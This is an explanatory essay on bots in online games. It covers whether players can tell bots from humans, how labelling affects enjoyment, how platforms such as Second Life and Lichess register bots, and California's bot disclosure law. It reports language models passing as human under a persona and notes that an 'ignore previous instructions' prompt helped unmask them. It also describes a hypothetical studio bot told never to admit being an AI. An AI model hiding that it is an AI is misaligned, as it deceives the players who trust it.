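In the cooperation experiments, researchers controlled what people believed about a partner, but players in ordinary games have to work out for themselves who is a bot. Tests of this ability date back to 2008. In them, people missed many bots and mistook many humans for bots. Other experiments keep a character's behaviour the same and change only what players believe about it. Players tend to enjoy a game less when they think their opponent is a computer, although the evidence is less consistent than the average result suggests.

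### The BotPrize contest

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by asking whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes a version of this test for games, the BotPrize contest, which began in 2008. It used Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooter in which characters fight in an arena. Roughly equal numbers of bots and humans played together, and all of them carried a "judging gun" as well as the usual weapons. They tagged opponents as human or bot by shooting them with it. A bot's humanness score was the percentage of the tags it received that were "human", and it needed more than 50% to win the grand prize.

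The first bots to manage this were MirrorBot, which scored 52.2%, and UT^2, which scored 51.9%, both in 2012. The other four bots scored between 16% and 36%. The human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially intelligent game bots pass the Turing test on Turing's centenary* (2012).

The winning bots relied on imitation and deliberate handicaps. When MirrorBot met a player who wasn't attacking it, it copied that player's movements, jumps and aim after a delay about as long as a human's reaction time. UT^2 replayed routes recorded from human players when it got stuck, and it pretended to use the judging gun. To keep it from shooting inhumanly well, its aim varied with its speed and the distance to the target.

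Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* reports that UT^2's score came from 27 judgements and MirrorBot's from 23. That works out at 14 "human" tags out of 27 and 12 out of 23, so either bot would have lost the prize if one of its "human" tags had gone the other way. These numbers are far too small to show that the bots seemed more human than the humans. The humans' 40% is still remarkable, because it means judges tagged people as bots more often than as people.

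In 2014 the organisers made the scoring harder by averaging the verdicts of judges in the match with those of outside observers. No player reached 50%, not even the four human judges. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues report the two sets of verdicts separately in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*. Judges in the match gave humans an average of 16.6% and bots 12.8%, while observers gave humans 68.0% and bots 63.6%. Humans therefore scored about four points higher than bots in each set, but observers' scores were about 50 points higher than those from judges in the match. On one low-gravity map, players spent most of their time gliding through the air, which made even the humans look like bots.

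Observers do better when they can compare bots and people directly. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024), 15 evaluators watched videos of the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and ranked four kinds of player by how human their movement looked. Humans ranked first, a bot that had learned how to move ranked second, and the game's commercial bot ranked last. Players in a live match can't compare bots and people side by side like this, and they also have to watch their opponents.

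### Conversations with language models

A character that talks gives players more evidence of whether it is a bot, but language models are now good at sounding human in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 participants take turns as interrogators and witnesses. An interrogator texted a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games.

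The researchers told some of the models to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With this persona, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen only 23% of the time, so interrogators were not just guessing.

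Interrogators knew that exactly one of their partners was a machine, but players in an online world usually don't have that information. The AI models tested are also old, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to detect. The persona matters for games because language-model characters nearly always have one, and slang and internet culture would suit the chat in many games. It would be risky for a studio to assume that players will easily recognize such a character as an AI.

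Interrogators' accuracy depended on how they questioned their partners. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at identifying the bots. A player could learn the methods that work, but using them on every new teammate would be tiresome for the human teammates.

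*Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an earlier test in which each interrogator talked to one partner at a time. The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time. The paper also reports that judges who couldn't ask questions themselves did worse than chance, which suggests that bystanders who only overhear a bot would struggle to identify it.

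### Hidden agents inside games

Players are better at spotting an AI when they know that a game contains one and have time to look for it. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, put one language-model agent into each of 21 online games of Mafia. In this game, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The researchers told all 64 participants that one player was an AI. When asked afterwards which player it was, participants answered correctly 59.6% of the time.

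Players in Eckhaus and colleagues' experiment correctly identified the AI about 60% of the time. An average game had about eight players, so guessing at random among the other seven would have been right only roughly 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a sign that people struggle to detect the agent. The agent used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for humans. It chose when to speak much as people do, so the length and wording of its messages may have given it away. Each of the wrong answers, about 40% of the total, named a human as the AI.

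In the classroom game in *Detecting AI Impostors*, three students chatted with three AIs that imitated them. On the first day, 79.3% of the students' votes correctly picked an AI. A random vote against one of the other five characters would be right 60% of the time at the start. On the second day, the researchers gave the AIs more personal information about the students, and the AIs' messages became more like the students' own. Accuracy still rose to 86.7%, but an increase of that size could be due to chance.

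By then the students had begun asking about things an AI could not know, such as "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" One asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI counted all six characters. The wall question works only for people in the same room, so strangers in an online world would need to ask about something else they share. The researchers also warn that students told to find AIs are more suspicious than people who normally assume they are talking to humans. Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy, who had not been told to look for an AI, gave no sign during play of noticing that it was one.

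Tests without conversation have had mixed results. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with a chess engine to imitate human players, including the blunders they make when short of time. In a test with human participants, the combined system's play passed as human in most trials. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people fought three kinds of agent, and nine found the one guided by a language model the most human. Some said an opponent seemed human when it adapted to the way they played. On average, though, the participants rated none of the three above neutral for human-likeness.

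Detection is therefore hard to summarise in one percentage. It depends on the game, the bot, and whether players have a reason to look.

### How many of the accused are human

Even a player who is fairly good at spotting bots will mistake many humans for bots if most characters are human. If 20 of every 100 characters are bots, and a player judges both bots and humans correctly 70% of the time, the player will on average identify 14 bots correctly and mistake 24 humans for bots.

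| | She says "bot" | She says "human" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **20 bots** | 14 | 6 |
| **80 humans** | 24 | 56 |

If a player judges 100 characters, 80 of them human and 20 of them bots, and is right 70% of the time about each kind, she will accuse 24 humans and 14 bots of being bots. So 63% of the characters she accuses are human, because humans outnumber bots four to one. She would need to be right more than 80% of the time for most of the characters she accused to be bots. At 70% accuracy, 89% of those she accused would be human if only five of the 100 characters were bots, and 30% would be if half were.

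The earlier test with GPT-4 suggests she would do worse. Interrogators in that test judged 33% of humans and 46% of AIs to be machines. At those rates, she would accuse about 26 humans and nine bots, so about three-quarters of the accused would be human.

Most players don't judge every character they meet. A cautious player would accuse fewer humans but also miss more bots. If she accused 10% of 80 humans and 30% of 20 bots, she would name eight humans and six bots, so more than half of the accused would still be human.

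Players can identify bots more accurately by checking account levels and profile settings, as they did in Marvel Rivals, but a studio can remove these clues at any time. Accurate labels would identify the bots and also clear human players who are wrongly suspected of being bots.

### Enjoyment when only the label changes

The simplest way to study the effect of a belief is to have everyone play the same bot and tell some of them that it is a person. Weibel and colleagues did this in 2008 with an online game in which the computer-controlled opponent always won. People who thought they had lost to a human reported more enjoyment and a stronger sense of presence, the feeling of being inside the game's world. The difference was largest for presence. Since both groups played a computer, better play by humans can't explain the result.

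Fodor, Mirza-Babaei and Good (2015) tested for the effect by measuring players' physical arousal instead of asking them how they felt. Twenty people played two matches of Call of Duty: Black Ops 2 against a bot, but were told that one of the opponents was human. Their arousal differed between the matches when they first encountered the enemy. At that point they had seen almost nothing of how it played, so they had little besides the label to judge it by.

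*Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of competitive games and combined results from nine of them. People enjoyed games against real or supposed humans more than games against computers, by 0.63 standard deviations. The lower end of the margin of error is about half that, which would still matter to a studio. At 0.63, if you picked one player at random from each condition, the one facing a human would report more enjoyment about two times in three. Sony Interactive Entertainment supported the research.

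Some of that difference may come from how the opponents behaved rather than from the label. Six of the nine studies disguised who the opponent was, but in the other three, people who thought they were playing a human really were. "Enjoyment" is a loose description, because the calculation also includes measures of arousal and of whether people chose to play again.

The wording of the label is a bigger problem. Two of the nine studies told people that the computer chose its moves at random, and in both the human opponent was an experimenter or research assistant. Few people would expect much of a contest against random moves, so these studies measure a dislike of mindless opponents as well as a dislike of computers. They provide little evidence about how people respond to a bot that plays well.

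A much larger review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), covered 162 studies in which the artificial partner performed as well as the human one. People still found the artificial partners less likeable and less competent. But the review found no significant difference in enjoyment, satisfaction or willingness to repeat the interaction. The evidence on enjoyment was too limited to distinguish a small effect from none.

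The two reviews can both be right, because Zhou and colleagues included customer service and teaching as well as games. A customer who wants a refund may not care who provides it, but a competitor is often part of what makes a game fun. Games were also among the settings where people liked artificial partners much less than humans. But the difference in likeability disappeared across the studies in which the partners looked the same. Bots and humans in an online game usually choose from the same bodies and costumes, so a small tag might reduce a bot's likeability less than the average for games suggests.

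An earlier meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues, from 2015, found that characters people believed to be human-controlled had more social influence than those they believed to be computer-controlled. Zhou and colleagues object that this analysis combined feelings, task performance and physiological measurements into a single measure of social influence. The objection is fair, because a player's heart rate and her opinion of her opponent could change in different directions, and a studio deciding whether to label bots would want to know about each.

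The studies that Zhou and colleagues combined ended in 2024, and only three of Ito's 20 studies called the opponent an "AI", while eight called it a "computer". Players who have spent years talking to chatbots may understand the word "bot" differently from Weibel's participants in 2008. The recent experiments on language-model partners mostly measure cooperation for money, so they can't show whether a labelled character that talks well is less fun to play against.

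### Blame and credit

Labels also affect how players judge their teammates. Merritt and colleagues (2011), in *Are artificial team-mates scapegoats in computer games*, had 16 people play variations of a team game with actual or presumed human and AI teammates. Players' beliefs about whether a teammate was human or AI changed how they assigned credit and blame, and led them to misjudge the teammate's skill. The study was qualitative, so it did not estimate the size of these effects.

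Zhou and colleagues found that people held artificial partners less responsible for outcomes than human ones, with a medium-sized difference. A player might therefore call a labelled bot useless but blame the studio for putting it on the team. The bot might also get less credit than a person would for a brilliant save.

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, Gall and Stanton gave 31 people an artificial teammate in a simple air-traffic-control game and varied the teammate's rank and how human it seemed. When the team failed, people blamed a human-like teammate of low rank less. A studio worried about unfair blame could change how it introduces a bot while still disclosing that it is one. For example, players might be more patient with "Trainee medic (bot)" than with "Commander (bot)".

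Unfairly blaming a bot can harm the humans around it, although the bot does not suffer as a person might. If a player wrongly assumes that the labelled medic is incompetent, she may run past it when she needs healing, and her team may lose. If the bot is standing in for an absent player, that player's reputation may suffer too. Without labels, teammates can also unfairly blame any human they suspect of being a bot, and the calculation above suggests that such suspicions will often be wrong.

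### Whether the preference is only prejudice

People in these experiments had more fun when they thought a bot was human, even though it behaved identically under both labels. This shows that players care whether their opponent is human. A studio could still read the result as a case for secrecy, because the label seems to reduce enjoyment without benefiting players. But the extra enjoyment comes from a false belief about something that matters to them.

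One reply is that players may care whether they are playing with a bot because of prejudice. They may assume that bots are stupid or predictable, as many older bots were, and enjoy a match less even when the bot in it is neither. The findings on skill support this. People rated artificial partners as less competent than human partners who performed equally well, and Merritt's participants misjudged their teammates. Telling such players that a character is a bot can therefore lead them to misjudge its skill.

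Suppose a player wins a duel ten to nine and then learns that her opponent was a bot. She might be disappointed because she thinks bots are easy to beat. She would be mistaken about this one, which nearly beat her, and seeing its record against human players could restore some of her pride. Or she might be disappointed because she wanted to beat a person, who would have minded losing and might have asked for a rematch. In that case she isn't mistaken about the bot, and improving its aim wouldn't make her less disappointed.

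Beliefs about bots can also be favourable. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that people changed their strategy against language models partly because they expected the models to reason well. A player with that belief might enjoy a labelled bot more, as a tougher challenge, or might give up early because she assumes she can't win.

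Experiments that change only whether the opponent is called "human" or "computer" can't separate a low opinion of bots' ability from a wish for human company, because the label affects both. Researchers could separate them by having everyone play the same bot, telling some players it was a person, and showing half of each group its true win rate against people before the match. If seeing the win rate removed most of the difference in enjoyment between the groups, players would mainly be objecting to the bot's presumed ability, and a studio could address that by displaying the bot's rating next to its tag. If the difference remained, players would be objecting to the lack of a human opponent, and only providing one would satisfy them.

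## How platforms register and label bots

When a studio fills empty player slots in a shooter with bots, it knows which characters are bots and can label them. When outside operators connect their own bots, the platform often has to rely on them to disclose it. Second Life and the chess site Lichess both require operators to declare their bots. Lichess then shows a tag to every opponent, while Second Life keeps the information where most users will never see it.

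### Second Life's scripted agents

Second Life is a virtual world, owned by Linden Lab, where people build places, trade and socialise through avatars. Linden Lab's *Scripted Agent Policy* applies to any program that automates access through the interfaces made for the viewer, the software people use to enter the world. Both a greeter that repeats one sentence and an avatar connected to a language model count as scripted agents.

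Second Life requires anyone who owns an account "primarily operating as a Scripted Agent" to declare it on a settings page. The stated purpose is to make account statistics and search results more accurate. Second Life measures a place's traffic by the minutes visitors spent there the day before, so landowners could use crowds of bots to raise their land's search ranking.

In October 2009, Linden Lab introduced a setting that let Second Life users flag accounts as bots, but nobody outside the company knew at the time what the flag did. Nino (2009), in *Second Life users can flag accounts as bots, to no effect*, compared the setting to inviting law-abiding gun owners to leave their names at the police station.

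The declaration became more useful to other residents in 2023. Linden Lab's *New Feature* announced a setting that lets landowners bar declared bots from their regions. That April, the company documented a marker that residents' scripts can read. Second Life Wiki's *AGENT AUTOMATED* includes code for a gadget that lists nearby declared bots when its wearer touches it.

A resident without such a gadget may see no sign that an avatar is a bot. Bots' profiles don't show their status. In *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, Bumping Pixels asks Linden Lab to change the account type shown there from "resident" to "scripted agent". Some owners label their bots voluntarily. Gwyneth Llewelyn, a resident, says her bots are labelled on their profiles and explain what they are when somebody touches them.

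Enforcement depends mostly on residents filing abuse reports, which staff investigate. Linden Lab can itself mark an account as a bot, suspend it or close it. Staff review all 350 to 400 abuse reports, of every kind, that arrive each day, according to modemworld.me's *June 2026 SL Trust and Safety User Group meeting* (2026). But residents have to suspect a bot before they report it, and they are least likely to suspect the best disguised bots. A few old accounts are also wrongly marked as bots because of a past promotion, so regions that bar bots may turn away the people who own these accounts.

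The region ban's bigger weakness is that it stops declared bots but lets undeclared ones in, as modemworld.me's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023) points out. An honest operator loses access to places that a dishonest one can enter until somebody reports the account. *Solution for Privacy Violating Bots* proposes detecting undeclared bots by their behaviour, such as teleporting constantly and sending the data they collect to an outside server. That might catch bots that gather data, but it would miss a bot that just stands in a bar and chats.

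### Linden Lab's own unlabelled characters

Linden Lab itself failed to label some bots, according to residents. In *Castaway Cove feedback*, Chaser Zaks describes an island that the company had staffed with AI characters. One was called Greeter Bot, but others had names that could have belonged to residents, such as xXFireEmberXx. None had the scripted-agent marker. Zaks identified them partly by noticing that their accounts were all about the same age.

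When Zaks asked whether one was a bot, it answered, "I am sorry, I am speaking with someone else right now." The answer may have been true if the software could hold only one conversation at a time, but a busy person might have said the same. Meanwhile, another visitor asked Zaks, a human, "Are you some kind of bot?"

The company launched its AI character project in December 2024 and soon suspended it because of residents' feedback. It later relaunched the project, then announced that it would pause or close it in September 2025, according to modemworld.me's *LL announce a pause in the current SL AI character designer project* (2025). Peter Stindberg, a resident who researches bots, recalls a backlash over the missing labels, but Zaks complained just as much that the characters were always too busy to talk.

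Setting the marker would have made the characters comply with the policy but wouldn't have helped newcomers much. Zaks wanted an "[NPC]" tag above the characters' heads that people without scanners could see.

### Lichess's BOT accounts

Lichess, a free chess site run by a charity, has a separate type of account for bots. Developers create one by registering an ordinary account and upgrading it. Lichess then shows the title BOT beside the account's name, where a grandmaster's account shows GM. The account must not have played any games before the upgrade, so an operator can't build up a human-looking record and then hand the account to a program. The upgrade is permanent, so the operator can't remove the title later.

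The tag also appears early enough for people to refuse a game. Bots can send and accept challenges, but Lichess does not let them use the lobby or the pools that pair waiting players automatically. Anyone who plays a declared bot has therefore challenged it or accepted its challenge. "noBot" is one of the preset reasons for declining a challenge. Lichess publishes a list of bots for people who want to play one.

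Lichess's original announcement barred bots from all tournaments and leaderboards, on the grounds that whoever had the biggest processor would win. A team page on the site shows that bot owners have since set up a team with its own leaderboard and bot-only tournaments.

Lichess labels bots but still changes a human's rating by half the usual amount after a rated game against one, which gives players a reason to try. It had tried something similar to leaving human ratings alone with its built-in computer opponents, but people didn't play seriously when they had nothing to lose, and this made the computers' ratings unreliable. A studio that wants an accurate rating for a labelled bot may face the same problem. Lichess says it can also withhold the points if somebody is exploiting a weak bot to climb the ratings.

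Lichess' *Fair Play* forbids people on ordinary accounts to use a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves. It also forbids software that plays moves through the normal website. The site looks for cheats by analysing the quality and timing of moves on its server and by collecting other signals from its website or app. Lichess originally let only BOT accounts play through an outside program because a cheat who bypassed the website would also have bypassed half of these defences.

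Lichess' *End of Year Update 2025* reports 185,997 complaints of cheating that year, about a quarter of all complaints. Moderators and automated systems took 191,508 fair-play actions, including actions against players who lost on purpose to lower their ratings. Neither number measures how many undeclared bots Lichess missed. A person who copies an engine's moves by hand from a second screen uses the website like a normal player, and if they copy only one or two moves a game, their moves may look normal too.

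### Giving operators a reason to declare

Lichess gives developers who accept the bot tag an official way to connect their programs. The rhythm game osu! also offers benefits. osu!'s *Bot account* says that developers can apply for bot accounts, which carry a white BOT badge and may send more chat messages than ordinary accounts. Second Life offers declared bots very little beyond permission to operate. In *Add option in estate settings for allowing ConvAI bots but not Scripted*, Send Starlight reports that a region set to bar bots refused a declared bot on its list of allowed visitors, although Linden Lab had said such bots could enter.

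The rewards persuade hobbyists who want people to try their chess engine, but they won't persuade anyone who needs to pass as human, such as a cheat climbing the ratings or a scammer looking for a lonely resident.

A platform that runs its own bots can label them without having to persuade outside developers to do so. PlayStrategy's *Bots are joining tournaments* explains that the site added bots to its less popular tournaments so that a lone player could still get a game. The bots' names all begin with "PST-". Papaya secretly used its liquidity bots for the same purpose.

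### Rules on other platforms

On Roblox, where users build games for one another, a game's creator must disclose its AI characters. Roblox's *Games with Generative AI* requires a visible notice at the start of a conversation with an AI and throughout the session, and offers the sample wording "This is an AI-powered conversation, not human." Creators must also declare the AI in a questionnaire about their game's content. Only adults whose age Roblox has checked can play games that are mainly about talking to a character without a time limit, or games in which a character remembers players between visits.

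VRChat's *Creator Guidelines* (2025) require outside applications to include a name and contact details in the requests they send to VRChat's servers. Other users do not see those requests, and the guidelines do not require a label on a bot's avatar.

| Platform | Rule on AI characters or automated accounts | What other users see | Date of rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roblox | Creators must disclose AI conversations; extended ones are for adults only | A notice throughout the conversation | Undated; current in July 2026 |
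| Fortnite's creator tools | None found | Not known | None found |
| VRChat | Applications must identify themselves to the company | No label required by the guidelines | April 15, 2025 |
| Meta Horizon Worlds | None found | Not known | None found |
| Discord | None found | A "verified" tag on popular bots, according to a Second Life resident | None found |

"None found" doesn't mean that Epic, Meta or Discord has no rule. The known rules cover different things. Roblox's notice is about generative AI, so a scripted bot that takes a player's place without talking doesn't need one. Lichess would tag that bot but has no special notice for a bot that talks. Roblox's rule applies to what creators put into their games, so it doesn't cover a player who lets a program run their avatar.

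### Steam's label for games made with AI

Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has an AI disclosure rule, but it covers content rather than bots. Since January 2024, its owner, Valve, has required developers to declare content that AI made during development and content that AI generates while the game runs. In early 2026, Valve narrowed this to output that players experience directly, according to Stuff. Developers write the disclosure in their own words in a text box. Shoppers can't filter games by it, and it's unclear what happens to a developer who leaves it out.

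More than 15,000 games and programs carry the disclosure. It may matter to people who object to AI artwork or want to know whether a studio replaced its voice actors, but players can't reliably tell from it whether they will face bots. A shooter with only human players would need the label if it contained AI-generated posters, while one that secretly filled half of each match with simple scripted bots might not.

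The disclosure for AI that runs during play comes closer, since it would cover a character whose speech is generated by a language model. But it is only a general notice, like Fortnite's, and the buyer may read it months before meeting such a character. Tim Sweeney, head of Steam's rival Epic, mocked the rule by suggesting that developers also disclose their brand of shampoo. That is a poor argument against labelling characters, whatever its merits as a comment on how games are made, because players deal with characters directly.

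### Agents that players bring in

A platform has less control over an AI agent that belongs to a player. It didn't build the agent, may not know it exists and can't test what it will say. The player may use it for something harmless, such as keeping a shop open overnight, or may want it to collect gold or flirt with strangers for money.

Many games ban automation, as World of Warcraft's publisher does. A ban is easy to explain and protects players who earned their rank or gold themselves. It also suits chess on ordinary accounts, where players are expected to do their own thinking. VRChat's guidelines forbid applications from asking for users' passwords or acting on behalf of another user, which would rule out a company that logs in as its customers and runs their accounts.

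Bans fit social worlds less well, because residents find some bots useful. Bumping Pixels built one that copies messages between a Second Life group and Discord, so a shop can answer customers while its staff are elsewhere. A total ban would remove that bot but miss those whose operators were willing to hide them. It would also end honest labelling, since nobody would label a bot that the platform forbids.

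In *Official AI Agent Bridge for Second Life Avatars*, Tina Ravenwood proposes an official way for agents to connect instead. Residents would give an agent its own avatar and a token, a limited digital key, in place of a password. The token might let the agent walk and chat but not touch the owner's belongings, or let it spend only the money in its own account. The owner could cancel it at any time. Linden Lab would know that every avatar connected this way was an agent and could label it without relying on the operator's honesty.

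Several residents hated the idea. One wrote, "Can we just not?" Giskard Triellis said that AI agents were already soliciting and scamming people in Second Life and that an official entrance would bring many more. Ravenwood replied that agents could already connect by unofficial means, so the choice was between controlled access and the unofficial access that already existed. This is a good reply to the claim that the bridge would let AI in, but making agents easier to connect would probably still increase their numbers, including well-behaved, labelled agents that some residents wouldn't want around. Ravenwood suggested that landowners could keep them out, which seems necessary for people who came to meet other people to accept the bridge.

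Ravenwood also tried an existing agent in Second Life. The agent said it remembered people between sessions, but the next day it couldn't recall any details of the conversation and eventually said it didn't store past conversations. An agent can evidently be wrong about itself without anyone intending to deceive. A platform that wants to tell people whether an agent keeps records of what they say should check the software or ask its operator.

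### What a missing label means when some operators lie

Labels can give players a false sense of security, because a character without one may still be a bot. Suppose 20 of every 100 characters are bots, and operators declare 15 of them. Five of the 85 unlabelled characters, or about 6%, are bots. Players still have better information than before labelling, when any character had a 20% chance of being a bot.

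But the remaining five belong to the operators who most wanted to hide. If players treat the absence of a tag as proof of a human, scammers may find it easier than before to win their trust with a bot. Llewelyn remarks that someone who wants to trick people with a sophisticated chatbot surely won't declare it. A platform should therefore avoid presenting an untagged account as a verified human unless it has checked.

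Asking operators for more information has the same weakness. Send Starlight suggests that bots declare their capabilities, much as phone apps request access to a camera, so that landowners could admit conversational bots but refuse those that track visitors. Starlight concedes that operators could lie about this too, and suggests that Linden Lab review the bots' code or approve trusted companies. A code review would be less informative for an agent whose operator can change its instructions in a minute than for a bot whose code stays the same.

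### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Another approach is to have players prove they are human, so that a bot can't pass as one just by not declaring itself. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has received only one such credential from the issuer. The issuer checks the person once, perhaps by inspecting an identity document or meeting them face to face. The person's device can then prove to a game that it holds a valid credential without revealing their name. In a well-designed system, each game receives a different code for the same person, so operators can't compare records to find the players they share. The code stays the same within each game, so its operator can still recognise a banned player who tries to return.

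Razer, which makes gaming hardware, announced in 2025 that it would link its player accounts to World ID, a system that uses iris scans to check that each person registers only once. SQ Magazine's *Reddit Introduces Bot Labels And Human Verification* reports that Reddit labels approved bots and may ask suspicious accounts to prove that a human is behind them with biometrics or a passkey, a login stored on the user's device. A passkey is weaker evidence than a personhood credential such as World ID, because one person can own several devices.

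Credentials would be most useful against large networks. The networks behind the bots in ranked Dota 2 matches averaged about 3,100 accounts each. If every ranked account needed its own credential, the average network would have to borrow or buy about 3,100 of them. Buying them at a hypothetical $10 each would cost about $31,000, and the network would have to pay again after each round of bans. This could ruin a business that earns a few dollars per account, but it wouldn't stop somebody who needs just one bot.

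Privacy is the most obvious objection. Players may not want to have an iris scanned before playing for an hour, and they can't change their irises if the data leaks. Supporters can reply that games need to receive only the proof, which limits what they learn about players, and that an issuer can delete the scan after checking it. Players still have to trust the issuer to delete it, and the risk seems out of proportion for a casual match.

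Credentials could also exclude people who have no identity documents, live far from a scanning station or are too young to register. Many Second Life residents keep more than one account and may not want others to connect them. Platforms could accept credentials from several issuers and let one person verify several accounts. They could also leave most of the game open to everyone and ask for proof only in ranked or cash modes. Reddit asks only suspicious accounts for proof, which spares most users, but many of the accounts it challenges may still belong to humans. A quick check harms these people less than a ban would, provided they can pass it.

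Account-sharing is the hardest objection to answer. A credential proves that a person obtained the account, but not that the same person is controlling the character now. The holder can sell the account, lend it or let an agent play on it. The game could ask for fresh proof before a tournament final or a large trade, which would make it harder to use an account whose verified owner was away or had sold it. A player who was present could still pass the check and then hand the controls back to the agent. A "verified human" badge therefore implies more than the game has checked. "Belongs to a verified person" would be accurate, though a player deciding whether to confide in someone might not notice the difference.

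### Identifying an agent and its owner

An identifier for an AI agent shows that a character is a bot and connects it to whoever is responsible for it. Bumping Pixels proposes this for Second Life. A bot could log in only if it was linked to a human-run account, and its owner would have to confirm the link. The owner would also pass a short test on the rules, keep payment details on file and state the bot's purpose. Anyone looking at the bot's profile could click through to the owner's.

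This would help a resident who wants a stuck bot moved out of their doorway. It also makes bans more effective, since the platform can act against an owner's other bots. In the tavern, Ines would learn which company ran the talkative traveller.

Publishing the owner's name can cause problems when the owner is a private person. Someone angry with a bot could harass its owner, and a player who uses an agent because of a disability might not want strangers to ask why. The platform could keep the name private and give other residents a button that forwards a message to the owner. There is little reason to withhold the name when the owner is a company.

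An identifier works only if the agent presents it. Ravenwood's bridge and Lichess's interface for bots therefore attach the label to the connection, so anything using the official route is labelled automatically. But an agent can watch the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard as a person does, without a special connection. Platforms would still have to look for those agents by their behaviour. The official route mainly reduces the number of unlabelled agents that belong to honest operators.

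### Accounts that a person and an agent share

Second Life's rule covers accounts that are "primarily" automated. Suppose Ines plays her character for 20 hours a week in the evenings, and an agent runs it for ten hours while she is at work. She apparently doesn't have to declare the account as a bot, and a friend who visits at noon may confide in software without knowing. If the hours were reversed, the account would count as a bot even while she was typing.

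Lichess is stricter. People who want to combine their own judgement with an engine's must use a BOT account, and the tag is permanent. This protects opponents well, but the tag doesn't always mean that no human is involved. VoteChess, one of the bots in Lichess's announcement, counts votes from people in the spectators' chat and plays the most popular move, so humans choose every move.

Lichess now makes an exception for software that passes on a person's moves. Someone with an electronic chessboard can connect it to an ordinary account, as long as no engine helps choose the moves. The same distinction would work for a player who speaks commands aloud or uses a program to translate her chat. Her character isn't a bot, because she decides what to do or say.

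When an account switches between a person and an AI agent, a tag that changes with the controller would be more accurate than a permanent one. The chat network Libera.Chat plans a similar "bot mode", which will tag each message from a program that has the mode switched on. Participants in its July 2026 meeting leaned towards requiring the mode for bots that send messages written by language models (Libera.Chat, *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). Tags on individual messages also help people who read the conversation later, after the owner has taken over from the agent.

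In a game, the tag above Ines's character could read "AI agent playing for Ines" whenever the agent connects with its own token, and disappear when she logs in. The platform would need to show the change clearly, because a friend in the middle of a conversation might not look at the tag. It should also tell the friend if the agent can read earlier messages, or if Ines will later read what the friend says to the agent.

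A single on/off bot tag doesn't work if Ines moves the character while a language model writes its chat. Tagging the character as a bot would mislead a duel opponent, who is fighting Ines, but leaving it untagged would mislead anyone talking to it. The platform could label the chat messages and leave the character's name unmarked. If an AI agent aimed her weapon while she wrote the chat, the label would belong beside the fight's result, assuming the game allowed such help.

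Some platforms won't be able to tell from moment to moment whether a person or an AI agent is controlling a character. They could at least label the account "sometimes run by an AI agent." That label is as vague as Fortnite's notice that bots may appear, but it limits the doubt to one character. A friend can also ask Ines directly, and if the agent is playing, it would have to say that she isn't there.

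## American state laws and their exceptions for games

Several American states require some bots to disclose that they are not human. Legislators wrote these laws for sales chatbots, election propaganda and AI companions, and the laws cover games mostly by accident. Almost none of them apply to a bot that fills a seat in a free match without talking. They may apply to a character that talks, depending on what it sells, what it can discuss and where the player lives.

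### California's bot law

California passed the first American bot law in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is unlawful to use a bot to communicate or interact with a person in California online if whoever uses the bot:

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so for the purpose of knowingly deceiving them about the content of the communication, and
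- is trying to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account in which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The account doesn't have to use AI, so a World of Warcraft account run by a script could qualify. An account that a person and a program share more evenly probably wouldn't. If a player controls her character for 20 hours a week and an agent controls it for ten, her account would not be a "bot", even while the agent is chatting with her friends. A shopkeeper built into the game may also fall outside the law, because it has no account.

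The law's ban applies to anything "online", with no minimum size, so it covers small studios as well as large ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the law as aimed at platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but that threshold appears only in the definition of an "online platform".

Suppose a player meets Marcus, a friendly swordsman who praises her fighting and tells her that a $20 dragon cloak would suit her. The studio runs Marcus with a language model, has given the account an ordinary-looking name and has instructed the model never to admit being an AI. That instruction would be good evidence that the studio intended to mislead her about Marcus's identity, and selling the cloak is the commercial purpose.

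Deception about content is harder to show. If Marcus claims to have bought the cloak and worn it for months, the claim is false and might persuade her to buy one. If Marcus says only that the cloak would suit her, the only obvious falsehood is the impression that a person thinks so. A court could count that impression as deception about content, but then almost any hidden bot that sells something would meet this condition. The Knight essay points out that the law is unclear about whether it has one intent requirement or two. A language model might also make up the story about wearing the cloak, as Cicero made up a girlfriend, and the studio could then argue that it had not knowingly deceived anyone.

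A bot that only fills a seat is much easier for a studio to defend. Its human-looking name may show an intent to mislead, but it sends no message that could deceive anyone, and it isn't selling anything. A lawyer could argue that easy wins keep people playing and that people who keep playing buy more costumes. But that link to a purchase is very indirect, and the lawyer would have to prove that the studio used the bot "to incentivize a purchase". The argument is stronger for a cash tournament, where a bot's score may persuade somebody to pay another entry fee, though Skillz relied on false-advertising law against Papaya.

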